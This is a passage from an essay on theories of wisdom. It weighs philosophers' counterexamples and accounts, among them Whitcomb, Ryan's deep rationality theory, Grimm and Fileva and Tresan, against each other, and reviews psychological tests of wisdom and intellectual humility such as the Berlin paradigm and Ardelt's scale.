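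Whitcomb uses the case of addiction against Aristotle, who held that practically wise people are virtuous and that weak-willed people are not. In this case, someone forces a sage into heroin addiction. Whitcomb regards addiction as a form of weakness of will, so Aristotle would have to say that the sage has lost his practical wisdom, which Whitcomb thinks is wrong. Aristotle could perhaps reply that the sage is compelled rather than weak, because someone else inflicted the craving on him. This reply would preserve the link between virtue and wisdom, but it would not help anyone who requires the sage's choices to be good most of the time.

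The last case is Mephistopheles, who knows what advice will lead Faust to a bad life, because that is the advice he gives. Whitcomb infers that Mephistopheles also knows what advice would lead Faust to a good life, and so knows how to live well. He is wicked, and his own life is bad, but he is not a fool. Whitcomb adds that, according to legend, the devil was once an angel. If he was wise as an angel and lost no knowledge when he rebelled, it would be odd to say that he became unwise.

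All the cases except bad luck rest on the principle that a change in someone's feelings and desires cannot remove his wisdom if he keeps his knowledge. Whitcomb uses this principle to reject virtue theories in general. He argues that wisdom is not a virtue, because a person who has a virtue reliably acts on it, but a wise person need not reliably act wisely.

### Replies to the counterexamples

The Stoics answered the problem of bad luck by holding that only virtue matters for a good life, and that health, wealth and reputation are at best things to prefer. A wise person could therefore live well, and even happily, while being tortured. They kept the success condition but changed what counts as success. On their view, the mother in the valley has lived well because she chose well and can bear what followed.

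Few people now believe that anyone can be happy while being tortured. A more modest reply is that wisdom requires acting well but doesn't require that one's life go well. The mother acted well, so she still counts as wise even if her life went terribly. On this view, the success condition is very close to a requirement to choose well reliably.

Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan reply that a wise person who became depressed would still value living well, live as well as she could, and try to get help. That is surely true of many depressed people, but Whitcomb's sage has stopped valuing anything except his dark room, and depression can leave a person unable to seek help. The Ryans also say that someone who does not care at all may be very knowledgeable but is not wise, because it is deeply irrational to know how to live well and refuse to try. The word "refuse" describes the reckless man better than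 it describes someone whose medicine has taken away his capacity to want things.

They also cite the *Bhagavad Gītā*, a Hindu scripture that treats steadiness of mind in misfortune as a mark of the sage. This is a good reason to expect a wise person to cope better than others with grief or disappointment, but a weaker reason to expect her to withstand a drug that acts directly on her mood.

A skill theorist can give the sage more credit. A swimmer with her arm in plaster cannot swim this month, but nobody thinks she has lost the skill, because she would swim if the plaster were off. Similarly, the medicated sage might have lived well for forty years and be likely to do so again when the treatment ends. Tsai says that judging whether a person knows how to live well requires looking at a significant amount of her life history, and the sage's history is excellent. The same reasoning covers the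 addict, at least for a while, but it would be harder to maintain that the skill was still there if the addiction lasted thirty years.

The first reply to Mephistopheles draws on the distinction between cleverness and wisdom. Aristotle holds that clever people and wise people are both good at achieving their ends, but that clever people may have the wrong ones. The two Ryans add that if wisdom is among the highest human virtues, it seems incompatible with being deeply evil. That conditional is reasonable, but it will not persuade Whitcomb, who denies that wisdom is a virtue.

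It may be more useful to ask whether Mephistopheles knows what Whitcomb thinks he knows. A vandal can wreck a watch without knowing how to make one, and Mephistopheles might likewise know how to ruin Faust without knowing how to build a life worth having. But a pupil who gets every answer wrong in a long true-or-false test almost certainly knows the right answers. Mephistopheles is like that pupil when Faust only has to choose whether to sell his soul, but it is much less clear that he could tell Faust how to build a good life.

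Even if the devil could tell him, one might doubt that the devil knows it in the right way. The devil may know that people need friendship as a zoologist knows that wolves need a pack, without seeing in it any reason to be a friend. Philosophers who think that grasping a reason involves being moved by it will say that he lacks part of the knowledge, while Whitcomb would say that he lacks only the desire. The disagreement about whether wisdom requires moral goodness is largely about which of these he lacks, and it is the same as the disagreement about Athena.

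### Which version each case defeats

The table shows whether Whitcomb's four characters and the reckless person are wise under each version, assuming that all five know how to live well and that "success" has its ordinary meaning rather than the Stoic one.

| What is added to knowledge | Unlucky | Depressed | Addicted | Mephistopheles | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | wise | wise | wise | wise | wise |
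| Success, or success through knowledge | not wise | not wise | not wise | not wise | not wise |
| Coherence with one's own values | wise | depends | not wise | depends | depends |
| Reliable good choice | wise | not wise | not wise | not wise | not wise |
| Appreciation | wise | not wise | wise | not wise | depends |
| Commitment | wise | not wise | depends | not wise | not wise |

Some verdicts depend on details the cases leave out. The depressed sage values only his dark room and sits in it, so his conduct fits his present values, though hardly the values he would endorse if he were well. If a reckless man values living well but gambles anyway, the appreciation condition does not exclude him. The addict counts as committed if he is struggling to stop.

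Whitcomb judges the characters in the first four columns to be wise, and Ryan judges the reckless person in the last column not to be wise. No row matches all five judgements, so anyone who shares them has to find a difference between the reckless person and Whitcomb's characters.

Three of them differ fairly obviously from the reckless man, because something outside them has interfered (a landslide, a medicine, a forced addiction), while he just does not bother. This suggests that a wise person is disposed to act on her knowledge of how to live well when no such interference prevents her, which is close to Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan's view that she is committed or disposed to living well. It is hard to say what counts as interference. A drug clearly does, but a violent temper inherited from one's father might be an obstacle to acting well or part of the character being judged.

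Mephistopheles does not fit this pattern. He knows how to live well and nothing prevents him, but he does the opposite, like the reckless man but with more malice. A reader who thinks Mephistopheles is wise should probably accept that a reckless person can be wise too. Most readers will find it easier to deny that Mephistopheles is wise.

Whitcomb can still explain why wicked sages are so rare. He compares them to people who know how to walk well but walk badly because of some strange desire. If knowledge nearly always leads to conduct, it will usually be enough when choosing an adviser. Relying on knowledge alone is much riskier when choosing a guardian for one's children or a trustee for one's savings, because that person makes the decisions herself, and knowing the right course does no good unless she takes it.

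### Four things to record

Someone who wants to measure wisdom in action has to decide which of outcomes, coherence, causation by knowledge, and commitment to record, because people can rank differently on each.

A single decision would show little. Ryle observed that one bull's eye may be a fluke, and that it takes a modest number of varied performances to establish that a soldier knows how to shoot. So suppose an investigator follows four people through 20 hard decisions each. Before each decision, she asks what the best course would be. Afterward, she records whether the person took it and what happened.

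| | Right course identified | Right course taken | Turned out well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 18 | 17 | 4 |
| Paul | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| Rosa | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Samir | 18 | 9 | 9 |

All four would score the same in an interview, since each can identify the right course 18 times out of 20. A person's knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often she identifies the right course and how often she takes it. The gap is 13 decisions for Paul, 9 for Samir, and 1 each for Nora and Rosa. Ranking the four by outcomes gives a different order, in which Paul, a lucky gambler, does three times as well as Nora, who is careful but unlucky.

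The gap between knowing the best course and taking it can mislead when an investigator calculates it from totals. Suppose a person faces twenty decisions, identifies the best course in ten of them, and takes it only in the other ten. The totals are equal, so the gap is zero, but she never did what she knew to be best. The investigator should therefore compare knowledge and action decision by decision.

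A person may know the right course and take it without the knowledge having caused the action. Rosa, for example, takes the right course because her sister insists on it. When her sister goes abroad, Rosa identifies the right course in 18 of the next 20 decisions but takes it in only 6. The investigator had to see how Rosa acted after her circumstances changed to discover her sister's influence. Another way to test whether knowledge causes action is to give a person new information that changes the best course and see whether her conduct changes with it.

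Coherence is easier to record, because the investigator can compare people's conduct with the values they say they hold, without deciding what they should have done. But Paul could score very well by announcing that he values excitement above all else.

Samir and Paul differ in commitment. Samir, who is addicted to gambling, has joined a treatment programme and given his brother control of his bank account. Paul says he means to be more careful but does nothing about it. Actions like Samir's are better evidence of commitment than a promise, though effort is hard to compare between people, since Samir may work harder for his 9 good decisions than Nora does for her 17. A friend judging Samir's character should take that effort into account, but a stranger thinking of making him a trustee would need to look mainly at how many good decisions he makes.

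## Whether wisdom needs truth, justification or understanding

The cautious person who knows almost nothing, the cruel scientist Glenda and the reckless man who knows how to live well each satisfy one account of wisdom without being wise. An obvious remedy is to combine the accounts. Sharon Ryan did this in her hybrid theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that S is wise if and only if:

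1. S knows a great deal, including both facts and theories;
2. S knows how to live well;
3. S does in fact live well; and
4. S has very few unjustified beliefs.

The first condition excludes the cautious person, the second excludes Glenda, and the third excludes the reckless man. The fourth excludes people like the politician Socrates questioned, if he had no good grounds for his opinions.

But each added condition may also exclude some wise people. The village grandmother fails the first, and the careful mother who lost her home in a landslide fails the third.

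In *On Wisdom*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complains that the theory mixes too many things together. For example, he regards having few unjustified beliefs as a consequence of being wise, not as part of the definition. If he is right, the fourth condition wouldn't exclude any wise person, but it wouldn't help explain what wisdom is.

### Ptolemy and the simulation

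Ryan abandoned the hybrid theory mainly because knowledge requires truth. One of her examples is Ptolemy, the second-century Alexandrian astronomer who put the earth at the centre of the solar system. In a passage that Grimm quotes, she points out that Ptolemy discussed his ideas with the best scientists of his time and had highly justified beliefs. But most of his beliefs about the solar system were false, so they were not knowledge.

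The same is true of much that other ancient thinkers believed. Ryan infers that a theory requiring extensive knowledge would exclude almost everyone who died long ago, including Hypatia, Socrates, Confucius, Aristotle and Homer. She thinks such bad luck should not count against a person, so she concludes that wisdom requires justified beliefs but not knowledge.

One weakness in this argument is that a person can have both extensive knowledge and many false beliefs. Ptolemy was wrong about the position of the earth, but he knew a great deal of geometry, and a defender of the hybrid theory could say that this was enough knowledge for wisdom. Ryan could answer that if Ptolemy meets the standard, so do many people today with an ordinary education.

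The argument is also much stronger against the first condition than against the second. Astronomy has changed almost completely since Ptolemy, while many ancient beliefs about how to live, such as that friendship matters more than money, still look true. Someone who thinks wisdom requires only knowledge of how to live well can therefore accept what Ryan says about Ptolemy's astronomy and still call Ptolemy wise.

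Ryan's other example is harder to avoid. A person has highly justified beliefs about many subjects but doesn't realise that she is trapped in a simulation like the one in the film *The Matrix*. Her experiences give her the same grounds for her beliefs as other people have for theirs, but most of her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Ryan thinks she could still be wise.

### The deep rationality theory

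In *Wisdom, Knowledge and Rationality*, Sharon Ryan (2012) proposed that a wise person is rational and deeply committed to becoming more rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this deep rationality theory as four conditions, each of which keeps part of an older account.

| S is wise if and only if | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| S has a wide variety of justified beliefs on a wide variety of valuable academic subjects | Factual knowledge | The beliefs may be false |
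| S has a wide variety of justified beliefs on how to live rationally | Knowing how to live well | The beliefs may be false |
| S is committed to living rationally | Knowledge put into action | S need not succeed |
| S has very few unjustified beliefs and is sensitive to her limitations | Accuracy and humility | S may be wrong about what she knows |

Living rationally involves more than reasoning well. Practical rationality involves having good reasons for one's actions, learning from mistakes and planning for many sorts of situations. Moral rationality involves having good reasons for one's views about right and wrong, though it does not require being a saint. Emotional rationality is compatible with strong emotion. Deep sadness is a rational response to the death of a loved one, but not ordinarily to spilled milk.

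The conditions also support one another. Someone could have very few unjustified beliefs by having very few beliefs, like the cautious person, but they would then fail the first two conditions.

According to *Wisdom Beyond Rationality* (Fileva and Tresan, 2012), Ryan's 2012 paper also requires a wise person to have a deep commitment to acquiring wider, deeper and more rational beliefs. Ryan added this because her student Matthew Robinson had objected that the hybrid theory ignored the value wise people place on learning. A learned woman of fifty who had lost all interest in learning more could meet its conditions.

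The deep rationality theory doesn't require truth or success, so it allows Ptolemy, the woman in the simulation and the unlucky mother to be wise. It still excludes the grandmother if she has no academic learning, because it requires justified beliefs on a wide variety of academic subjects. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Ryan co-wrote and which says that lacking access to a modern education should not count against being wise. Fileva and Tresan make a similar objection on behalf of people with a narrower focus, such as Gandhi and the Roman historian Tacitus. They add that a single parent in unexpected financial trouble may be wise to put off some kinds of learning.

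### What the deceived sage gets wrong

Grimm replies to the simulation example by imagining Confucius trapped in it. This Confucius still knows that friendship, fairness and respect for others are important. He even knows that knowledge is important, and he has good strategies for getting it, such as revising his beliefs when he meets evidence against them. But he thinks there is a tree in front of him and three disciples at his side, when there is only computer code.

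He therefore meets two of Grimm's three conditions, since he knows what matters and how to pursue it, but he is badly wrong about where he stands. Grimm concludes that on the whole he falls short of wisdom. Ptolemy is a better candidate, because a man mistaken about the planets may be right about his friendships and his own character.

Grimm thinks people are somewhat tempted to call the deceived Confucius wise and somewhat tempted, often more strongly, to deny it. His theory explains this wavering because it implies that Confucius does well in some respects and badly in another. The deep rationality theory implies that Confucius is simply wise, and Grimm counts this against that theory.

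Wavering is rather weak evidence because it has other explanations. People may hesitate because Confucius cannot give useful advice about his surroundings, which is a different defect from being unwise. They may also be imagining different simulations. In the film, many people inside the simulation are real, and their minds are connected to it. If the disciples were like that, Confucius would have real friends, and his mistake about the tree would seem much less important.

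Smith, the complacent husband, could have noticed that his wife was unhappy, so his mistake about his marriage reflects badly on him. Confucius, however, has no evidence that anything is wrong. The standing condition treats the two men alike, while a theory based on justification can explain why Smith seems foolish and Confucius only unlucky.

### Justified beliefs that seem to rule out wisdom

Fileva and Tresan agree with Ryan that a person can be wise despite false beliefs about physics or geography, and perhaps even in a simulation. But they think false moral beliefs can disqualify a person from being wise, however well justified those beliefs are.

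In their example, a man reads an argument that killing unwilling innocent people for their organs is right whenever it saves more lives. He can't reasonably be expected to find the argument's subtle mistake, and everyone he has good reason to regard as a moral authority accepts its conclusion. He comes to believe, with justification, that he should give up his own children for their organs if the benefits are large enough. If he is wise by Ryan's standard, he will be ready to do it, which doesn't sound like wisdom.

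Ryan could deny that the man's belief is justified. If an argument implies that a man should hand over his children to be killed, that is a strong reason to suspect the argument, and a wise person would probably trust the suspicion. But less shocking examples are easy to find. A man who grows up among respected and learned people who all defend slavery may have quite good grounds, by ordinary standards, for believing that it is just.

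If such a man isn't wise, his failure is partly bad luck. Fileva and Tresan accept this. They point out that wisdom depends on intelligence, and that nobody deserves full credit for their intelligence, so luck already affects who is wise.

Another objection is that Ryan's conditions may not resolve conflicts between the kinds of rationality. A colonel receives an order to send his troops up a hill. He justifiably believes that obeying would be immoral and that disobeying would ruin him and disgrace his family. He can meet all of Ryan's conditions and still not know what to do, although wisdom would help in such a situation.

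According to Fileva and Tresan, Ryan anticipated this and answered that a wise person has justified beliefs about what is more important to focus on and is committed to doing what is best. Fileva and Tresan ask what "best" means here. If it refers to a further kind of rationality, Ryan needs to say which kind. If it doesn't refer to rationality at all, then wisdom is not just rationality. And if it means whatever a wise person would choose, the definition is circular.

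Fileva and Tresan suggest that wisdom is a capacity to judge and can't be reduced to a set of beliefs. The psychiatrist Leslie Farber once hosted a discussion at which an eminent professor talked about the good in a way that seemed to have nothing to do with anybody's life. Farber listened for about twenty minutes, cleared his throat, waved a hand, and interrupted to ask what the professor himself thought. Fileva and Tresan consider this wise, but they doubt that Farber had a justified belief about how long to wait or how many times to clear his throat. He also needed some courage to interrupt.

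Even if Farber had no such belief beforehand, he may have formed one on the spot from what he could see of the room. That would make the example less damaging to Ryan, but her theory would still not explain how he formed the right belief at the right moment. Many people would say that this ability was his wisdom. Ryan defended her theory against these critics in *A Deeper Defense of the Deep Rationality Theory of Wisdom* (2017).

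### Advice taken on trust

Shane Ryan argues that wisdom requires understanding how to live well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two related reasons for requiring understanding rather than knowledge. Understanding involves a more flexible grasp of a subject, and a person who knew how to live well only because someone had told her would not be wise or able to do what people expect of a wise person.

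Suppose Leila has a wise aunt and has written down all her advice in a notebook for twenty years. One entry says that Leila should never lend money to her brother. This is true, and because the aunt is extremely reliable, most philosophers would allow that Leila knows it. Then her brother asks for money for his daughter's operation. Leila can't tell whether the advice still applies, because she doesn't know whether her aunt was worried about his gambling, the resentment that loans cause in families, or Leila's own savings. Someone who understood that the problem was gambling might pay the hospital directly, and could explain that decision to the rest of the family, while Leila could only show them the notebook.

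A defender of knowledge can reply that Leila just knows too little. If her aunt had also written down her reasons, Leila would have known about the gambling and could have worked out what to do. Some philosophers argue that understanding is nothing more than knowledge, such as knowledge of why something is so. But no notebook could cover every case, so Leila would still have to apply the reasons to cases her aunt had not foreseen.

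Grimm could reply differently. He is inclined to think that wisdom involves a kind of knowing how that does not reduce to knowing facts. If so, he can say that Leila knows many truths about living well but doesn't yet know how to live well. The remaining disagreement would then be fairly small, and would concern people who can adapt to new cases but can't explain what they are doing. Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan consider such people badly placed to advise others.

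Understanding seems to be compatible with some false beliefs but not others. A historian can understand why a war began while being wrong about the date of one battle, but not while being wrong about who was fighting. Similarly, Ptolemy's false beliefs about astronomy needn't have affected his understanding of how to live, whereas the man who would give up his children has misunderstood something central, however good his grounds are. Requiring understanding fits both judgements better than requiring justification or requiring that all the relevant beliefs be true.

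Cases in between are harder. Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature, which is a serious mistake about how people should live together, but he also wrote perceptively about friendship, courage and anger. If understanding comes in degrees, he may have been quite wise, though less wise than he would have been without that belief. If wisdom is all-or-nothing, we have to decide which mistakes are bad enough to exclude a person, and it is not obvious how.

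Understanding how to live well also fits into a combined theory. In *Wisdom, Not Veritism*, Shane Ryan adds that a wise person rarely fails to believe as she should, and that she is committed both to living well and to better understanding how to do so. These requirements keep part of the accuracy, knowledge and action accounts without demanding academic learning or success. The grandmother, Ptolemy and the unlucky mother could all be wise under this theory. So it seems the accounts can be combined, as long as each contributes a weaker condition than its supporters first proposed.

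### Scoring the answer, the grounds or the understanding

An investigator would score the same advice differently depending on which of these theories they used. Suppose that Leila, Oscar and Max each recommend what to do in 20 family dilemmas. Leila relies on her aunt's notebook, which covers most of the dilemmas. Oscar reasons carefully, but a laboratory mix-up has given him false medical reports for most of the families. Max guesses and is very lucky.

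The investigator then changes one important fact in each dilemma and asks again. By then the laboratory has corrected its reports, but Leila's notebook does not cover the new versions, and Max is no longer lucky.

| | Right answers | Answers with good grounds | Right answers after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 18 | 18 | 7 |
| Oscar | 5 | 18 | 17 |
| Max | 18 | 2 | 4 |

Leila ties with Max if only the answers count, and with Oscar if only the grounds count, because trusting a very reliable aunt is a good ground. If both count, as they do for knowledge, Leila is clearly ahead. Oscar comes first only when the investigator tests whether people can extend their judgement to new cases.

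Scoring people's reasons partly avoids the problem of having no answer key, because an investigator can often recognise careless reasoning without knowing the right answer. But she needs to find out what information each person had, and people can think up good reasons after they have decided.

To test understanding, the investigator needs dilemmas that nobody has prepared for, and should vary both relevant and irrelevant details. Leila's answer about the loan should perhaps change if her brother has stopped gambling, but not if he asks on a Tuesday. Someone who revises her advice after every change understands the case no better than someone who never revises it. The investigator should also score explanations separately from answers, because a person like Farber might handle nearly every new case well and still be unable to say how he knew when to interrupt.

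## What tests of wisdom in people show

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom since the 1980s. Their main methods differ in what a person has to do, and each comes closest to a different account of wisdom.

| Test | What the person does | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| Humility questionnaire | Rates general statements about herself | Humility |
| Recalled disagreements | Reports what she did in particular arguments | Humility |
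| Confidence ratings | Answers questions and says how sure she is | Accuracy |
| Berlin paradigm | Thinks aloud about another person's problem | Knowledge of how to live well |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Rates statements about her thinking, self-reflection and compassion | Knowledge joined to character |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | Recalls a conflict and reports how she reasoned about it | Parts of humility and knowledge |

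None of these tests tracks, over many decisions, whether a person does what she knows to be best, so they are least suited to measuring wisdom as the fourth account defines it, as knowledge put into action.

Many of the results are correlations, written r. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means one tends to fall as the other rises. In research on personality, .10 counts as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large.

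### Rating one's own humility

Most studies of intellectual humility use a questionnaire. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", and researchers average their ratings.

Self-ratings of humility can mislead, because a humble woman who is aware of her faults may give herself a 3 out of 5 while an arrogant man gives himself a 5. In *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance*, Meagher, Latendresse and Rowatt (2015) quote an archbishop who told a newspaper, "Many people say I embarrass them with my humility."

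Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, call this the "humility paradox" and point out that the arrogant man may be sincere. If he never notices his mistakes, he has no reason to doubt that he would admit them, so promising him anonymity would not help. Even someone who sees herself accurately would find the questions hard, because she would have to remember every time the evidence went against her, judge how she reacted, and average the results.

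An alternative to self-ratings is to ask other people how humble someone is. In the first of two studies by Meagher and colleagues, strangers worked on tasks together and then rated one another, but they did not agree about who was humble. In the second, the raters had worked together on a course for months, and they did agree. In both studies, people who rated themselves as humble tended to have an inflated view of themselves, but the group's ratings of humility were unrelated to inflated self-views.

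Self-ratings can still be informative. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, the questionnaire's open-mindedness section helped predict how much people overclaimed their knowledge, beyond what a general personality test predicted. Ratings by others also have limits. They seem to require months of acquaintance, and raters can agree for the wrong reason, such as a colleague's quietness.

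### Humility in an argument

A more direct test is to watch people disagree. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, recorded 303 people in 116 small group discussions about university tuition fees in England. One member of each group secretly worked for the investigators and resisted whatever the others agreed on.

Linguists then scored how much each person dominated the discussion, engaged with what others said, and spoke as if no one could challenge her. They could count a talkative person as humble if she responded warmly to others, and someone who said very little as arrogant if she spoke with complete certainty and ignored everyone else.

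The participants had also filled in a four-part humility questionnaire. The correlations between its parts and the linguists' scores ranged from −.07 to .05, so the questionnaire was practically no use for predicting who would be humble in the debate.

A defender of questionnaires could say that fifteen minutes is a small sample of anyone's behaviour. As a rough check on this reply, we can use the study by Rudnev and colleagues, who asked people to recall three recent disagreements: one of their choice, one in which they had turned out to be wrong, and one in which they had turned out to be right. For each, people said whether, and how much, they had done each of six things, such as listening carefully or trying to convince the other person. The final samples were 357 English-speaking and 236 Spanish-speaking people in the United States, and 2,567 people in 136 villages in rural Honduras.

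The same person's humility varied a great deal from one argument to another. Differences between people accounted for only 26% of the variation in humility among the English speakers, 19% among the Spanish speakers and 44% in Honduras. If 26% is about right for the English debaters too, even a perfect measure of someone's general humility would correlate only about .51 (the square root of .26) with her humility on one occasion.

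The defender is right to expect a modest correlation, but .51 is well above zero, and a sample of 300 people is large enough to detect a much weaker connection. The linguists' scores were also more than noise, since people who had first spent a few minutes writing about a value that mattered to them scored higher than people who had written about drinks. The most likely explanation is that the questionnaire measured how people think of themselves much better than how they argue.

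Asking people to recall particular arguments seems to improve the measure. Among the English speakers, the scores correlated at .28 with a standard humility questionnaire and hardly at all (−.01) with the wish to make a good impression. In all three samples, people reported more humility when they had been wrong than when they had been right.

The method still depends on what people say about themselves. A person can recall being wrong only if she noticed it, so those with the least humility may have little to report. In the English-speaking sample, the investigators paid $3 to people who could recall one event and $10 to those who completed all the questions, which gave people some reason to invent events. In Honduras, the difference between being wrong and being right appeared only after the investigators corrected statistically for people's tendency to say yes to everything.

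In the Honduran study, men scored slightly higher than women, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whom people had disagreed with. Women more often recalled disagreements with their children and others of lower status, and people reported more humility towards their superiors. A farmhand who listens carefully to his boss may be humble, or he may be afraid of losing his job. On the view that humility lies between arrogance and servility, these are very different, but the six questions do not separate them.

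### Asking about accuracy and testing it

In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, Double (2025) had people judge visual displays, solve puzzles from a standard reasoning test, and say how confident they were in each answer. Double compared their confidence with their answers and also asked them how good they were at monitoring their own thinking.

On many of the measures, people who thought they were better at monitoring themselves were worse at it. They tended to be more confident in general and to get more answers wrong. The politician whom Socrates questioned would fit this group, and his opinion of his own accuracy would have misled an investigator.

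There is some evidence that humble people make better judgments. The preprint *Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability* describes a survey in which 999 people in the United States read summaries of invented studies about renewable energy, chose between two interpretations of each, and rated their confidence. Those with higher humility scores chose correctly more often. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, even after the investigators adjusted for how often they chose correctly.

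The humbler people were no less confident overall. In *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024) also found that humbler people had better insight into their own judgements but were not generally more cautious in their answers. Cleo, who says "I don't know" to everything, is therefore a poor example of the people who score highly on these scales.

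These results are somewhat at odds with the failure of the questionnaire in the English debates. Perhaps people who score highly think more carefully about evidence on their own, but lose the advantage when someone argues with them. According to the preprint, earlier studies of humility and accuracy gave inconsistent results, so it would be unwise to rely on the connection between the two yet.

### Thinking aloud about a stranger's problem

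The best-known test of wisdom as knowledge comes from Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and their colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Their Berlin model treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, according to the summary in *Imagining and building wise machines* by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues.

A participant hears a short problem and thinks aloud about it. In one well-known example, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the participant has to say what one should consider and do. Trained raters then score a transcript on five criteria:

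1. Factual knowledge: does the person know about human nature and the course of a life?
2. Procedural knowledge: does she know ways of handling such problems, such as how to give advice and when to wait?
3. Context: does she consider the girl's age, culture, family and period of history?
4. Differences in values: does she recognise that people have different priorities?
5. Uncertainty: does she recognise how much she does not know, and have some way of dealing with it?

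Someone who says only that 15 is too young to marry would get a low score. They would do much better by agreeing that it is usually a bad idea, but asking whether the girl is dying, has just lost her parents or lives where early marriage is normal.

The two knowledge criteria closely fit the living-well account, and the uncertainty criterion adds some humility. Raters score the quality of the thinking, so the test needs no answer key.

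Under this scoring, a participant can earn marks by mentioning considerations without weighing them, while a wise aunt who saw at once that the girl was trying to escape a violent home, and said only that, might score poorly. The criterion about values may also worry readers who think some values are mistaken. Swartwood and Tiberius think one can accept it and still deny that a culture's attitudes settle what is wise, and a person can recognise that people have different priorities without approving of them all.

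Most importantly, the problem leaves out the participant's own life. She learns nothing about herself from it and has nothing to lose by her answer. Smith, the husband who does not see that he is ruining his marriage, could therefore score very well.

### Ardelt's dispute with Baltes

In 2004, the sociologist Monika Ardelt criticised the Berlin test mainly for this omission. She argued that it measures intellectual knowledge about life, which anyone can write down in a book. In her view, wisdom exists only in people, and a sentence in a book becomes wisdom when a reader has understood it through experience and has changed because of it.

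Her own test, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, has 39 statements in three parts. The cognitive part concerns the desire to understand life as it is, so a person who agrees that "ignorance is bliss" scores lower. The reflective part concerns looking at events, and one's own role in them, from several sides. The third concerns compassion for others.

Baltes and Ute Kunzmann replied in the same year that wisdom is both a body of knowledge about good judgement and conduct, found in a culture's proverbs, scriptures and laws, and something that individual people attain to some extent. They thought no single person could hold all of it, so a psychologist who studied only wise people would miss much of what there is to know about wisdom.

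Each side seems to be right about a different question. It makes sense to say that the *Analects* contains wisdom, even if none of its living readers are wise. But owning the book does not make anyone wise, as Leila's notebook of her aunt's advice showed. Someone looking for an adviser needs to know whether a particular person is wise, so Ardelt's question is the relevant one in that case.

Ardelt's scale asks people to rate themselves, which brings back the humility paradox. A man who deceives himself about his motives will sincerely report that he examines them. Agreeing with statements about compassion also doesn't show that a person has ever helped anyone. Ardelt had a better idea of what to measure, but the Berlin group's method was better because their raters at least judge something the person has done.

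### Wise reasoning and the 2020 consensus model

The psychologist Igor Grossmann, one of Rudnev's co-authors, has tried to measure wisdom in situations people have actually faced. In the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which he developed with Justin Brienza and others, people recall a particular conflict they have been through and report how much they recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered other viewpoints, stayed open to change, looked for a compromise, and saw the situation as an outsider would.

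Rudnev and colleagues gave this scale alongside their own questions about the same disagreement. Their humility scores correlated more strongly with considering other viewpoints (.53) than with recognising the limits of one's knowledge (.32). That is slightly worrying for a test of humility, and is probably because many of the six questions are about listening to the other person. The correlations disappeared when the two tests concerned different events, so how well someone reasoned in one conflict poorly predicted how humble they would be in another.

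By 2020 there were several rival theories of wisdom. The MORE model focuses on the psychological resources people build up to cope with life's challenges, such as ways of managing uncertainty. Balance theory focuses on using one's abilities for the common good, by balancing one's own interests against those of others and the short term against the long term. That year, Grossmann and a large group of colleagues surveyed wisdom researchers and proposed a model of what the theories had in common.

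Johnson and colleagues call the shared core of models of wisdom "perspectival metacognition", which means managing one's thinking by considering different points of view. It includes intellectual humility, sensitivity to context, and balancing people's interests. They illustrate it with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Most of the models add concern for others and the common good.

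This consensus keeps the humility account as one component and leaves some room for moral goodness, but gives much less weight to knowledge than the Berlin model does. Daphne's humility helps her patient only because her colleague knows the history and she knows enough cardiology to use it. Agreement among researchers is also weaker evidence than it looks, since many of them built the tests and would expect wisdom to consist of what their tests measure.

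The consensus also implies that wisdom is fairly common. According to Johnson and colleagues, most people show these skills to some extent and have moments of both wisdom and folly. Whitcomb wanted a theory to explain why wisdom is hard to get. The two claims are compatible if moments of wisdom are common but reliable wisdom is rare, which is also what the wide variation in each person's humility suggests.

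### Other people's problems and one's own

King Solomon was known for wise judgement, but his own household and kingdom ended badly. In 2014 Grossmann and Ethan Kross tested whether ordinary people also reason less wisely about their own problems than about other people's. In three experiments, a total of 693 people reasoned about problems in a close relationship, such as a partner's infidelity. Some imagined the problem happening to them, and others imagined it happening to a friend.

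People reasoned more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own. They were more likely to recognise what they did not know, consider other people's perspectives, and look for compromise. The difference disappeared when the investigators told people to think about their own problem from a distance. Older adults showed the same pattern as younger ones.

The experiments suggest that people can often reason well about a problem but fail to do so when the problem is their own. That makes the reckless man who knows how to live well seem less unusual, and it means that tests using strangers' problems will tend to overestimate how wise people are. But the participants only imagined the infidelity, and the investigators scored their reasoning, not their actions. A person might reason well about her own marriage and still send a furious message.

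### Whom people call wise

Philosophers' arguments about wisdom often appeal to what people would say about a case, so finding out what people do say is useful. In 2002, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues asked people to name someone wise and someone intelligent. The two lists barely overlapped. Gandhi was a typical choice for wisdom and Einstein for intelligence.

This supports Grimm's claim that people think first of moral and spiritual leaders, and it counts against the view that most people mean extensive factual knowledge when they talk about wisdom. It does not show that people would deny that Einstein, one of Ryan's examples, was wise, because a survey that asks for one name identifies the most typical case and doesn't test how people judge borderline ones.

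Rudnev, Grossmann and an international team published a broader study in 2024. People in 16 groups across 12 countries rated various kinds of individuals, and themselves, on 19 characteristics, and then rated how wise each was. Two broad qualities emerged in every region. One was being reflective, which includes thinking before acting, and the other was being aware of people's feelings and social situations.

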